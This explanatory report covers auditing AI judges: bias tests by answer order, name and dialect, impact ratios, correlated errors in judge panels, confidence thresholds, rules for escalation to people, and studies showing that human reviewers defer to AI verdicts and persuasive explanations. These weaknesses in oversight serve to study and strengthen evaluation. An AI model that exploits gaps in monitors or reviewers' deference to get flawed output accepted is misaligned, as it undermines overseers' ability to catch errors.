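The right remedy depends on why a judge overrates its own answers. If it gives higher scores to its own style, a judge with a different style should help. If it can't detect the errors in its answers, another model helps only if it is better at detecting them. In both cases, a model is a poor choice as the only judge of its own work because it will pass too many bad answers.

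### Swapping the order of the answers

When a judge compares two texts, an auditor can show it the same pair in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. Pakull and colleagues ran this test on discharge summaries. Judges that score one item at a time can also be sensitive to order. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) used four small models to check 49 chatbot responses against regulatory checklists. Changing the order of the checklist questions lowered a judge's agreement with the reference labels by up to 25 points.

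The test misses any bias that doesn't depend on position, such as a preference for the judge's own text or for longer answers. In the medical study, an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher, although longer answers may also have been more complete.

Randomising the order, as Xu and colleagues did, keeps position from distorting an average, but it doesn't help an applicant who happened to be shown second. For decisions about individuals, the judge has to compare each pair in both orders. Silva and colleagues describe a method that does this when one model compares two judges' verdicts. If the two results conflict, the employer can treat the pair as a tie.

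### Changing only a name or a dialect

A counterfactual test compares a model's verdicts on two cases that differ only in a feature that should not matter. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 such pairs through each model. Only the pairs with different verdicts reveal a bias. With GPT-3.5-turbo, only the applicant with the White name got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black name got one in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

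An auditor should report the number of reversals in each direction as well as the gap, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of only 3 points, but its verdicts changed with the name in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, and most of these changes cancelled out in the average. Some may have been reactions to a particular name rather than to race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, which makes it harder to mistake the effect of one unusual name for the effect of a group.

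In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT gave different scores to identical essays when one was labelled as written by a "White" student and the other by a "Black" student. One such pair proves little, so an auditor needs many essays, plus repeat runs with the label unchanged, to know how much of the difference comes from the label.

This test covers only the signal that the auditor changes. A judge that ignores names may still react to a school, an address or a gap in employment. Dialect is harder to test than names because somebody has to rewrite the text. Most benchmarks automate the rewriting, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* warns that the results understate the effect of real dialect. Texts by people who use the dialect are a better test, but they make it harder to keep everything else equal. The auditor should also test the judge in the format it will use in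 practice, because *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found stronger bias when models compared texts directly than when they scored them separately.

### Comparing groups at equal quality

Another approach compares the judge's errors on real work between groups whose work human raters scored the same. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) did this with 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Speakers of 11 languages wrote equal numbers of the essays. The judge was an open model tuned on 480 other essays that people had scored.

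Comparing average scores would have been misleading because the groups differed in how well they wrote. Human raters had put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the top band, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers'. Gayed therefore compared essays within the same human-rated band. In every band, the judge gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages. Of the essays that people had rated low, the judge also gave low ratings to 66% of the East Asian group's, but only about 48% of the European group's. A weak writer was thus more likely to get an undeservedly high band if their first language was European. An auditor could not have detected this from the judge's overall agreement with the human bands, which was 78%.

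However, some of the gap may be legitimate because the bands are wide. The middle band covers human scores from 2.5 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. Because German speakers wrote better essays overall, more of their middle-band essays may have been close to 3.5, and a fair judge would score those higher. Checking this would require the exact human scores, but the public data contain only the bands. The test also treats the human ratings as correct, so it can't detect a bias that the judge shares with the raters.

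### The impact ratio

The impact ratio compares how often people from different groups are selected:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a judge selects 30% of one group and 40% of another, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. An employer can calculate this ratio from ordinary records without human labels, and legal bias audits of hiring tools rely on it. US employment guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

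The ratio doesn't account for which applicants were qualified. If 30 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified and 40 of 100 in the other, a judge that selects exactly those applicants scores 0.75. A judge that picks 40 people at random from each group scores a perfect 1.0.

The ratio also depends heavily on how many people pass. A gap of two percentage points gives a ratio of 0.96 if the selection rates are 48% and 50%, but 0.60 if they are 3% and 5%. When nearly everyone passes, the ratio can be close to 1 even though one group is rejected far more often. If a judge rejects 2% of one group and 6% of another, the ratio is 0.94 ÷ 0.98 = 0.96, but people in the second group are three times as likely to be rejected. An auditor of a lenient judge should therefore compare rejection rates as well.

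### Why agreement with biased labels hides the bias

Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each contain 50 people who could do the job. Recruiters accepted all 50 from group A but only 35 of the 50 from group B, and rejected everyone else. An employer then tunes a judge on these decisions until it reproduces them exactly:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted by recruiters | 50 | 35 |
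| Accepted by the judge | 50 | 35 |
| Judge's agreement with recruiters | 100% | 100% |
| Share of suitable applicants the judge accepts | 100% | 70% |

The judge agrees perfectly with the recruiters in both groups, so comparing its errors at equal human-rated quality also shows no difference. A fair judge that accepted all 50 suitable people from each group would look worse, because it would agree with the recruiters on only 85% of group B. The impact ratio of 0.70 would raise an alarm, but it can't show whether the recruiters were unfair or group B had fewer suitable applicants. A name-swap test would find the bias only if the judge identifies members of group B by their names.

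The last row of the table requires evidence that doesn't come from the recruiters. One source is later outcomes, such as whether the people hired did the job well or whether pupils passed the next course. But these outcomes exist only for people who got the chance, so nobody knows how the 15 rejected applicants would have performed. An employer could interview a small random sample of the applicants the judge rejects, which would also reveal mistakes the judge makes in every group. Outcomes can also be biased if they are a manager's opinion.

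The other source is new labels from people who took no part in the original decisions and can't see names or the earlier verdicts. Raters can still notice a dialect when names are removed, so some of them should know it well enough to tell its regular features from mistakes.

### Can one judge audit another?

A second model can check the first without the expense of fresh human labels, but this works only if the two models make different mistakes. Models often choose the same wrong answer, and Kim and colleagues found that this overlap was greater between models from the same company and between models with the same underlying architecture. Models from different companies can also share mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

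Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much such overlap reduces the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The reference label for each pair was the majority verdict of 100 people. The formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

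where *k* is the number of judges and *c* is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset *c* was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs in the main dataset, but 29 of those unanimous verdicts were wrong.

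Using a different kind of automated judge may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models and decision models, which return only probabilities, agreed with each other more than either did with the human labels. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the decision models. Some of these apparent errors may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but the rubric left out, in which case a clearer rubric would help more than another judge.

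Some evidence suggests that a well-chosen auditor can improve a judge's verdicts. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, exam questions with a misleading sentence added. The sentence claimed that most people favoured a wrong answer, claimed that leading experts did, mentioned an irrelevant detail, or gave the user's opinion. An auditor, a second model from another family, then read the question along with the judge's reasoning and answer, and gave the final verdict. Nobody told it to look for bias. On a mixture of all four kinds of question, the best auditor raised accuracy from 0.822 to 0.844.

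That gain is small, and Wang and colleagues themselves treat differences of a few points as possible noise. The results for each kind of misleading sentence show much larger effects in both directions:

| Auditor | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Irrelevant detail | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
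| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

GPT-4o was the best auditor for three of the four biases but didn't help with bias from users' opinions, where GLM-5 raised accuracy by 23.5 points. No auditor improved on the judge's own accuracy when the added sentence was irrelevant. When Wang and colleagues matched the auditor to the bias, accuracy on questions held back for testing reached 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o was always the auditor and 80.5% with no audit. Matching the auditor to the bias requires knowing in advance which bias is present, and an organisation often won't know.

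The study also doesn't establish that an auditor from another family is better than one from the same family. Its same-family test used a different, smaller Qwen model as the first judge, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Since all the biases came from added sentences, the study doesn't show whether an auditor would notice a judge marking down a dialect.

An organisation that wants an automated auditor should therefore test several candidates with the judge it uses, on items that contain the bias that concerns it and have a known correct verdict. A model's own resistance to bias is a poor guide to how well it will audit. Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of the majority-opinion questions correctly alone, more than any other model, but only 40% after reading Qwen's reasoning. It may be safer to collect the auditor's verdict before showing it the judge's, and to send disagreements to a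 person, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

The organisation should also measure how often the judge and the auditor are wrong on the same items, and choose the pair with the fewest shared errors from those that are accurate enough. People whose labels were not used to train the judge should check a random sample of the verdicts on which both models agree, since the people who supplied those labels may share the judge's bias.

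## Which verdicts should be sent to a person?

A judge can return a million verdicts while people read a few thousand, so an organisation needs a rule for which items to escalate to a person. If it escalates everything the judge fails, and real failures are rare, most of the escalated items will be fine.

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, and 100 of them are serious failures. A judge catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which makes it far more accurate than the Mayo Clinic judge. It flags the 100 failures plus about 10,000 good answers, so about 1% of its flags are real failures. Reviewers who spend two minutes on each flag would need about 337 hours to check them all. For half of the flags to be real, the judge would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in every 10,000 good answers.

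### Five ways to choose

Organisations can choose items for review in several ways, and each misses different errors:

| Way of choosing | What a person sees | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Verdicts the judge is unsure about | Mistakes the judge makes confidently |
| Disagreement | Items on which several judges, or several runs, differ | Mistakes they all make |
| High consequence | Verdicts that could seriously harm someone | Mistakes in verdicts that looked harmless |
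| Appeal | Verdicts that the affected person contests | Mistakes in the person's favour, and those nobody notices or contests |
| Random sampling | A fixed share of all verdicts | Most rare errors |

Low confidence and disagreement both miss errors that judges share and hold confidently, and models often do make the same mistakes.

Choosing verdicts by their consequences avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how sure the judge is. For example, an employer could have a person review every rejection. But if the judge rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, the person still has to review most of the applications. Somebody also has to predict which verdicts matter, which can be difficult. An answer about a recipe can look harmless but be dangerous if the person asking has an allergy.

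Appeals can bring in facts the judge didn't have, such as the reason for a career break. However, few pupils will appeal a mark that is too high, and the results of appeals are a poor measure of the judge's error rate. Suppose a judge rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Twenty people appeal and 15 win. The success rate for appeals is 75%, although only 10% of the rejections were wrong. The other 85 wrong rejections remain uncorrected.

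### How reliable is a judge's confidence?

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured the confidence of AI judges that pick the better of two texts. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72% of pairs of chatbot answers. The probabilities it gave its own verdicts were off by 22 points on average, mainly because they were too high. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number barely helped to find errors. Given one correct and one incorrect verdict, it was more confident in the correct one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

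Their alternative shows the model five examples of one person's choices and asks how that person would choose on a new pair. It does this for five people and averages the results, so confidence is low when the simulated people disagree. This cut the average error in confidence from 22 points to about 10. When the researchers replaced the people's choices with random ones, the error was still 11 points. On this dataset, most of the benefit seems to come from averaging several differently prompted runs rather than from imitating real people. On summaries, the real choices made more difference: the error was 4 points with them and 8 with random ones.

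A judge's confidence can be a poor guide to which verdicts to accept. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested a rule that accepts a GPT-4 verdict whenever its confidence is at least as high as the target agreement rate. On two of the four datasets, the accepted verdicts' agreement rate fell below the target in every run.

For judges that give scores, *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) proposes calculating a set of scores that is likely to include the one a human would give. The organisation accepts the verdict if the set contains only one or two scores, and a person should review it if the set covers the whole five-point scale. When scoring fluency and relevance, different judges tended to have wide sets for the same documents, which suggests that the width reflects how hard a document is to score. The widths hardly matched across judges for coherence.

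### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues also show how to turn a confidence measure into a statistical guarantee. An organisation chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. It then sets a confidence threshold:

1. People label about 500 items drawn at random from the kind the judge will handle. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence figure for each.
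2. The organisation starts with a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how many of the verdicts above it disagree with the human labels.
3. From that count, it calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If the limit is no higher than 10%, it lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the calculation.
4. At the first failure it stops, and it uses the last threshold that passed. Verdicts above this threshold stand, and the rest go to a stronger judge or a person.

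Suppose that at one threshold the judge keeps 200 verdicts, of which 12 (6%) disagree with people. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is 8.8%, which is below 10%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge keeps 300 verdicts, of which 27 (9%) disagree. This threshold fails because the upper limit is 11.5%, even though the observed rate is below 10%. With no disagreements, the judge must still keep at least 22 verdicts for the upper limit to fall below 10%.

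The researchers tested the method on three models that are now old, starting with the cheapest and moving to a stronger one when confidence was too low. They compared it with a simpler rule that used GPT-4 alone and set the threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without the upper limit. Each row covers 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Items | Target agreement | Runs that met it, simpler rule | Runs that met it, with the guarantee | Share of items judged, with the guarantee |
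|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 47.5% | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 54.4% | 91.0% | 63.2% |
| Mixed benchmark that allows ties | 80% | 56.5% | 90.2% | 42.6% |

The guarantee held about as often as it should, but it left between 37% and 57% of the items without a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reduces that share by first giving uncertain items a second kind of automated evaluation. People still have to review the rest, and *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) calls the design of that review an open problem. One reviewer per item may not be enough, because people also agree less on the items that the judges leave undecided. When Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair of chatbot answers, an average of 90% chose the majority answer on the pairs the judges decided, compared with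 82% on the others.

The guarantee also covers only the average over the verdicts kept. With a million summaries and a 90% target, the judges would keep about 557,000 verdicts. Up to 55,700 of these could be wrong, and none would go to a person. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a limit that holds overall can fail within groups, so these errors could fall mostly on one group.

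When failures are rare, a judge can also meet such a target by confidently passing everything. An organisation that cares about missed failures should therefore set a separate, much stricter target for the items the judge passes. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) also warns that a guarantee of agreement with people does not show that a verdict is correct.

### When the items change

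The calculation assumes that the labelled items and the later ones are random draws from the same population. A new chatbot, a new group of applicants or a new exam question can break that assumption. Changing the rubric or the judge model also invalidates the threshold, because the old confidence figures came from a different judge.

A mild change in the answers being judged may do little harm. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The judges still met the target in more than 90% of runs. At a target of 85%, though, they kept only 55% of the items, down from 63%. But both groups of chatbots were answering the same kind of request.

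Saeed and colleagues tested how small decision models, the judges that return only probabilities, handle larger changes. They introduced new subject matter, changed how often each answer was correct, reworded the options or removed the correct one. They wanted to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below 10%. The models exceeded that limit in 5 to 15 of 27 tests when plain confidence was used, compared with 3 to 5 when a score combining several warning signs was used. The method accepts a one-in-ten risk of exceeding the limit, so about three failures would be unsurprising even if the data had not changed. The combined score therefore worked fairly well in these tests, but the researchers state that no guarantee is possible for changes nobody has seen.

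Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no method can guarantee well-calibrated confidence on a new task without labels from that task or further assumptions. A judge can produce identical confidence figures on two new sets of items even though it is mostly right on one and mostly wrong on the other. In their tests, rescaling the judge's confidence with just 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a correction carried over from the old task. However, 16 labels are too few to set a new guaranteed threshold at 90%.

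An organisation can watch the mix of verdicts to know when to collect fresh labels. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix in each batch of 50 with the usual mix. This detected 95% to 99% of the changes in how often each answer was the correct one. Monitors based on confidence missed these changes. If a judge that usually fails 5% of items starts failing 15%, either the items or the judge has changed, and people should label a new sample to find out which.

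### What disagreement finds

When several judges assess the same item, the organisation can send a person the items on which they disagree. Kohli's panel of nine models gives a rough estimate of how well this would work. The panel's majority was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items, and the judges disagreed on 681 items, including 251 of those 280. A person who reviewed all 681 could therefore correct up to 90% of the errors, but would have to read about two-thirds of the items. The other 29 errors were unanimous, so the rule would not send them to a person. Kohli found that every judge was wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 22 of the 51, the judges did not all give the same wrong answer, so the rule would still send those items to a person.

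Running one model several times is a cheaper way to find disagreement. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) propose this for student work, with people reviewing the answers that a model grades inconsistently. This can catch grades that vary by chance, but not misreadings of the rubric that the model repeats in every run.

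Dussert's GOVLLM, the tool behind the regulatory checklists mentioned earlier, treats disagreement among its judges as a sign that the law is unclear. The judges score a chatbot's answer for compliance with rules on matters such as privacy and transparency. If their scores are too far apart, a person decides instead of a majority vote. This is appealing because a vote can hide a real legal question. For example, Dussert expects experts to disagree about whether a response to someone thinking of leaving therapy is supportive or subtly pressures them to stay.

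The evidence doesn't yet show that disagreement among the judges means the law is unclear. Dussert alone labelled the 49 test cases, and the four judges were small models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Averaged over three question orders, their agreement with the labels ranged from 51.5% to 69.1% on yes-or-no questions. A judge at 51.5% is close to guessing and will often disagree with the others even when the law is clear. With so few cases, the figures for single criteria could be off by about 30 points.

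Dussert left testing the disagreement signal for later work. A good test would have several lawyers label the same answers independently, to see whether the judges split on the answers that divide the lawyers. GOVLLM would also have to assign more than one judge to each criterion in everyday use, because it currently assigns only one and so can't detect disagreement.

### Directing a small number of human checks

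An organisation with time to check only a hundred verdicts could choose the ones whose review would improve the most verdicts overall. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this, which estimates how likely people are to agree with each of a judge's choices between pairs of answers. People check some of the uncertain choices, and the system uses their answers to update its estimates for similar pairs. It then reverses the choices it estimates are wrong, including many that nobody has checked.

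On coding questions, it improved two judges by very different amounts:

| Judge | Comparisons | Human checks | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2,949 | about 101 | 63.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,884 | about 279 | 53.7% | 77.7% |

Standard methods did worse than AURA despite using about six times as many checks. The best of them reached 63.2% for GPT-5.4, slightly below the judge's original agreement, and 59.2% for Qwen. Checking 101 of GPT-5.4's choices at random and correcting only those would fix about 36 errors, a gain of 1.2 points, compared with AURA's 3.3. The larger gain for Qwen is less informative about auditing because Qwen was right only slightly more often than chance. AURA had to replace much of Qwen's judgment, and the results varied by almost 10 points between runs.

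How AURA chooses items for human review accounts for little of its improvement. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AURA gained 3.33 points when it used its own selection method and 2.80 when it chose items at random, a difference of about half a point. Without the step that spreads evidence to similar pairs, agreement fell by about 10 points under either method. Random checks also make it possible to measure the judge's error rate.

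### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and student chatbots. Its staff use 21 automated judges to look for failures such as mishandled safety concerns, false claims or excessive praise. The judges check responses after they are sent, and their flags go to analysts who decide whether to change the product. A separate system alerts teachers in real time when students enter worrying content.

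*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false flags overwhelmed the analysts. After a supplier upgraded one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, though the responses had not become worse. The team also had a second model re-examine 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations, and it failed to confirm 94% of them. Some of that 94% may still have been real failures, since the second model could be wrong too, but most of the flags weren't reproducible.

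For 16 of the evaluators, the team replaced the single verdict with a panel of three to five runs of the same model, using the same rubric. An item goes to the main queue only if every run fails it. The process stops as soon as one run passes the item, which keeps the cost close to that of a single run. Items with split verdicts go to a lower-priority list. The team also chose the best model for each evaluator and softened most of the rubrics.

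A softened rubric might fail a response only if the fault is unambiguous or dominates the response. The old rubric for excessive praise failed a response with three phrases of strong praise close together, even if it also gave the student useful corrections. The new one fails a response only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise is obvious on a first careful reading and crowds out the teaching.

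To measure the effect, the team used 2,482 responses to invented but realistic prompts, most of them designed to be difficult. It also created 570 examples of serious failures, 12 to 79 for each evaluator. In one, a student mentions self-harm in an essay and the chatbot comments only on the writing. People reviewed every created example and dropped any borderline ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
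| Flags on the 2,482 responses | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among those flags | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were real | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Planted failures caught by the weakest evaluator | 73.3% | 100% |

The reduction in false flags, from 3,978 to 45, is too large to be an accident, but the exact figures are less certain. The team audited the earlier flags with fixed rules plus human assessment, and the later ones entirely by hand. If the rules dismissed some real failures, the 0.6% figure is too low. The team also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 responses it used to report the results, so the evaluators may do worse on new responses.

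The 48.9% also doesn't describe the flags analysts review every day, because the test set contained at least one real failure per 100 responses, while Rohlfs and colleagues found real failures too rare in ordinary use to measure. Ordinary responses probably get fewer false flags too, but without labelled samples of them, nobody can say what share of the daily flags is real.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the rubrics rather than the panels. When the team kept the rubric fixed on three safety-critical evaluators but required three failures in a row, rather than one, to raise a flag, flags fell by only about 40%. If the flags had been random, this change would have removed nearly all of them. Most instead came from evaluators consistently applying a rubric that was too strict.

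Catching every planted failure is good evidence that an evaluator catches obvious failures, but weak evidence that it catches milder ones. If each run has an 80% chance of catching a moderate failure and the runs are independent, five runs will all catch it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Rubrics that require a failure to dominate the response will also pass an otherwise good answer that contains one bad sentence. Even for serious failures, the evidence for some evaluators is limited, since catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

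Rohlfs and colleagues accept that requiring unanimity for a flag misses milder failures, because their analysts' time is scarce. They say the rule would be wrong for a system that blocks harmful content as it appears. They did not test whether the softened rubrics treat groups differently, including pupils still learning English. When an automated judge assesses people, the rule's effect depends on what a flag does. Requiring unanimity protects applicants from unreliable verdicts if a flag means rejection, but it could leave some patients without help if they need a flag to see a doctor.

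### Why some reviews have to be random

MagicSchool used to include random samples of real responses in its tests, but dropped them because they contained too few failures to help with tuning. This was a sensible way to save money on tuning, but the company can't use planted failures to measure how many real ones get through. It relies on user complaints to find new kinds of failure, which works only if users notice the failures.

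Only random sampling gives an unbiased error rate, because other methods select items that differ from the rest. Suppose a judge returns 10,000 verdicts, and reviewers read the 1,000 with the lowest confidence and find 200 errors. That 20% error rate doesn't apply to the other 9,000, and reading more low-confidence verdicts won't show what their rate is. If reviewers also read 450 of the 9,000 at random and find nine errors, they can estimate that about 180 of the 9,000 are wrong, with a standard error of about 60. The judge's overall error rate is then about 3.8%, and almost half of its errors are among the 9,000 higher-confidence verdicts.

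Random review is much weaker at finding rare failures. If 100 of a million answers are serious failures, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. If the sample contains no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 answers in the million. Planted cases are a useful supplement because they test whether the judge can recognise failures that a random sample would rarely include.

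The random sample has to include both passed and rejected items, whether or not anyone complained about them. In hiring, reviewers would read the files of applicants the judge passed and of rejected applicants who never appealed. In an exam, they would re-mark scripts from pupils who accepted their results. An organisation should draw this sample before applying any other escalation rule and set aside reviewers' time for it, or a long queue of flagged items will take up that time.

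## Do human reviewers catch a judge's mistakes?

Human review helps only if the reviewer notices when a verdict is wrong, and there are good reasons to doubt that reviewers reliably do. People tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias), and their own estimates stay close to the first figure they see (anchoring). Long runs of false alarms, like those MagicSchool's analysts faced, give reviewers even less reason to look closely.

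### Green's critique of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made entirely by machine, 14 rely on officials to use their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that these documents rarely cite evidence that people can do the job, and that most research suggests they can't.

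People seem to be poor at telling which of an algorithm's outputs to trust. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Court judges in several parts of the United States often overrode the recommendations of risk-scoring tools, but frequently to detain people recommended for release. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. Part of the problem is that an organisation usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes.

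Green also argues that requiring human review makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although the chief and the suppliers had put an unreliable system into use.

Most of this evidence concerns numerical scores and predictions, which are quicker to take in than a language model's written verdict. In one exception, staff who screened child welfare reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Green would allow human review only if an agency first shows evidence that its particular form of review works.

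### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a large test of this kind, run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

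About a third of the professionals chose without AI recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't prevent discrimination. Professionals who worked alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and reversed to favour men with the generic AI. The generic AI also influenced choices against Italians. People were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

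Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, though, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They rejected much of its advice, but apparently without singling out the discriminatory part, so a slight influence in the same direction still changed the overall result.

The professionals may have had a financial reason to accept the bias, since the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% versus 85%). Employers can have the same incentive. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

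People deferred much more in a University of Washington experiment, in which they picked three of five candidates to interview (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled race. Without AI advice, participants chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates (*BiasLab*, 2026). When simulated AI advice favoured one group, the 528 participants followed it up to 90% of the time (*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026). The equal qualifications may explain some of the difference from the European study, because they left people with little else to base a decision on.

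### What happens when people see the verdict first

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much AI suggestions anchor people's choices in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers read quotations from community discussions about COVID-19 and marked which of 20 themes each one mentioned, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Groups who worked unaided chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. Groups who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, whether or not the researchers disclosed that the suggestions came from an AI.

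Anchoring also biases reference labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because the themes being labeled were open to interpretation and experts may anchor less than crowd workers.

People also correct fewer of a model's mistakes on questions with a known answer when they see the model's answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. On the items that a Claude Sonnet model got wrong, the most common answer among three unaided people was right 36.7% of the time. It was right only 20.6% of the time when the three people saw up to three candidate answers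 from Sonnet, each with a short reason.

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people did better on the items Sonnet got right. An organisation tracking only overall accuracy would not have noticed that its reviewers were correcting far fewer errors. Shi and colleagues call the comparison observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the fall in corrections, but a second kind of help from another model led to a similar fall.

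When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of items and 16% on another. They couldn't have been deferring to the model's ranking, because they saw the candidates in random order and without confidence figures. The wrong answers themselves probably looked more convincing.

### Do written reasons help people find errors?

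So far, the evidence suggests that written reasons make people accept more verdicts without reliably helping them reject the wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had 125 high school graduates judge an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and saw one of five kinds of explanation:

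| Shown with the answer | Accepted when the answer was right | Accepted when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only seeing arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the sample is too small to be sure. With 25 people per group, each figure in the last column rests on about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance. People's ratings were a poor guide, since they most often called the one-sided argument helpful, yet people who saw it accepted wrong answers at the highest rate. The researchers deliberately chose people who probably couldn't check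 the answers themselves. An expert reviewer may get more from a written reason, because it indicates what to check.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice faults in the reasons themselves. Each of 800 people read one AI verdict on whether the behaviour in a scenario was morally acceptable, along with the AI's reasoning. The researchers had planted a flaw in much of the reasoning, and asked everyone whether it contained an error:

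| Flaw in the reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

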